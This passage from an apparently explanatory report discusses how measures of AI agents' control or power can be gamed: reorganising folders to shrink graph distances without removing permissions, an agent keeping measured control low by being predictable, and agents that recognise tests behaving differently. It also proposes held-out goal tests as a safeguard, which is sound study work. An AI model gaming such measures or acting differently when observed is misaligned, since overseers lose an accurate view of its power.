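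Structural measures can be abused in the same way. Suppose the firm moves all its departments into a new branch called "Company", one level below the top of its file tree. The distance between finance and engineering falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and arrows may disappear from Parisel's graph, although every agent can still read and write exactly what it could before. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a team told to reduce the number of arrows may find it easier to reorganise folders than to remove permissions.

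If the aim is to keep an agent's measured control low, the agent can also achieve this on effective empowerment or Jaques and colleagues' formula just by being predictable, however much others arrange their behaviour around it.

One safeguard is to train an agent on one measure and test it on another. For instance, the test could give the agent randomly chosen goals that were not used in its training and count how many it can reach against strong opponents. If its score on the training measure has risen but it reaches no more goals than before, training has improved only the score. The test is harder to interpret if the agent can recognise it. Smith and colleagues didn't control for whether their agents realised they were in an experiment, and note that realising this could have made the agents more or less restrained.
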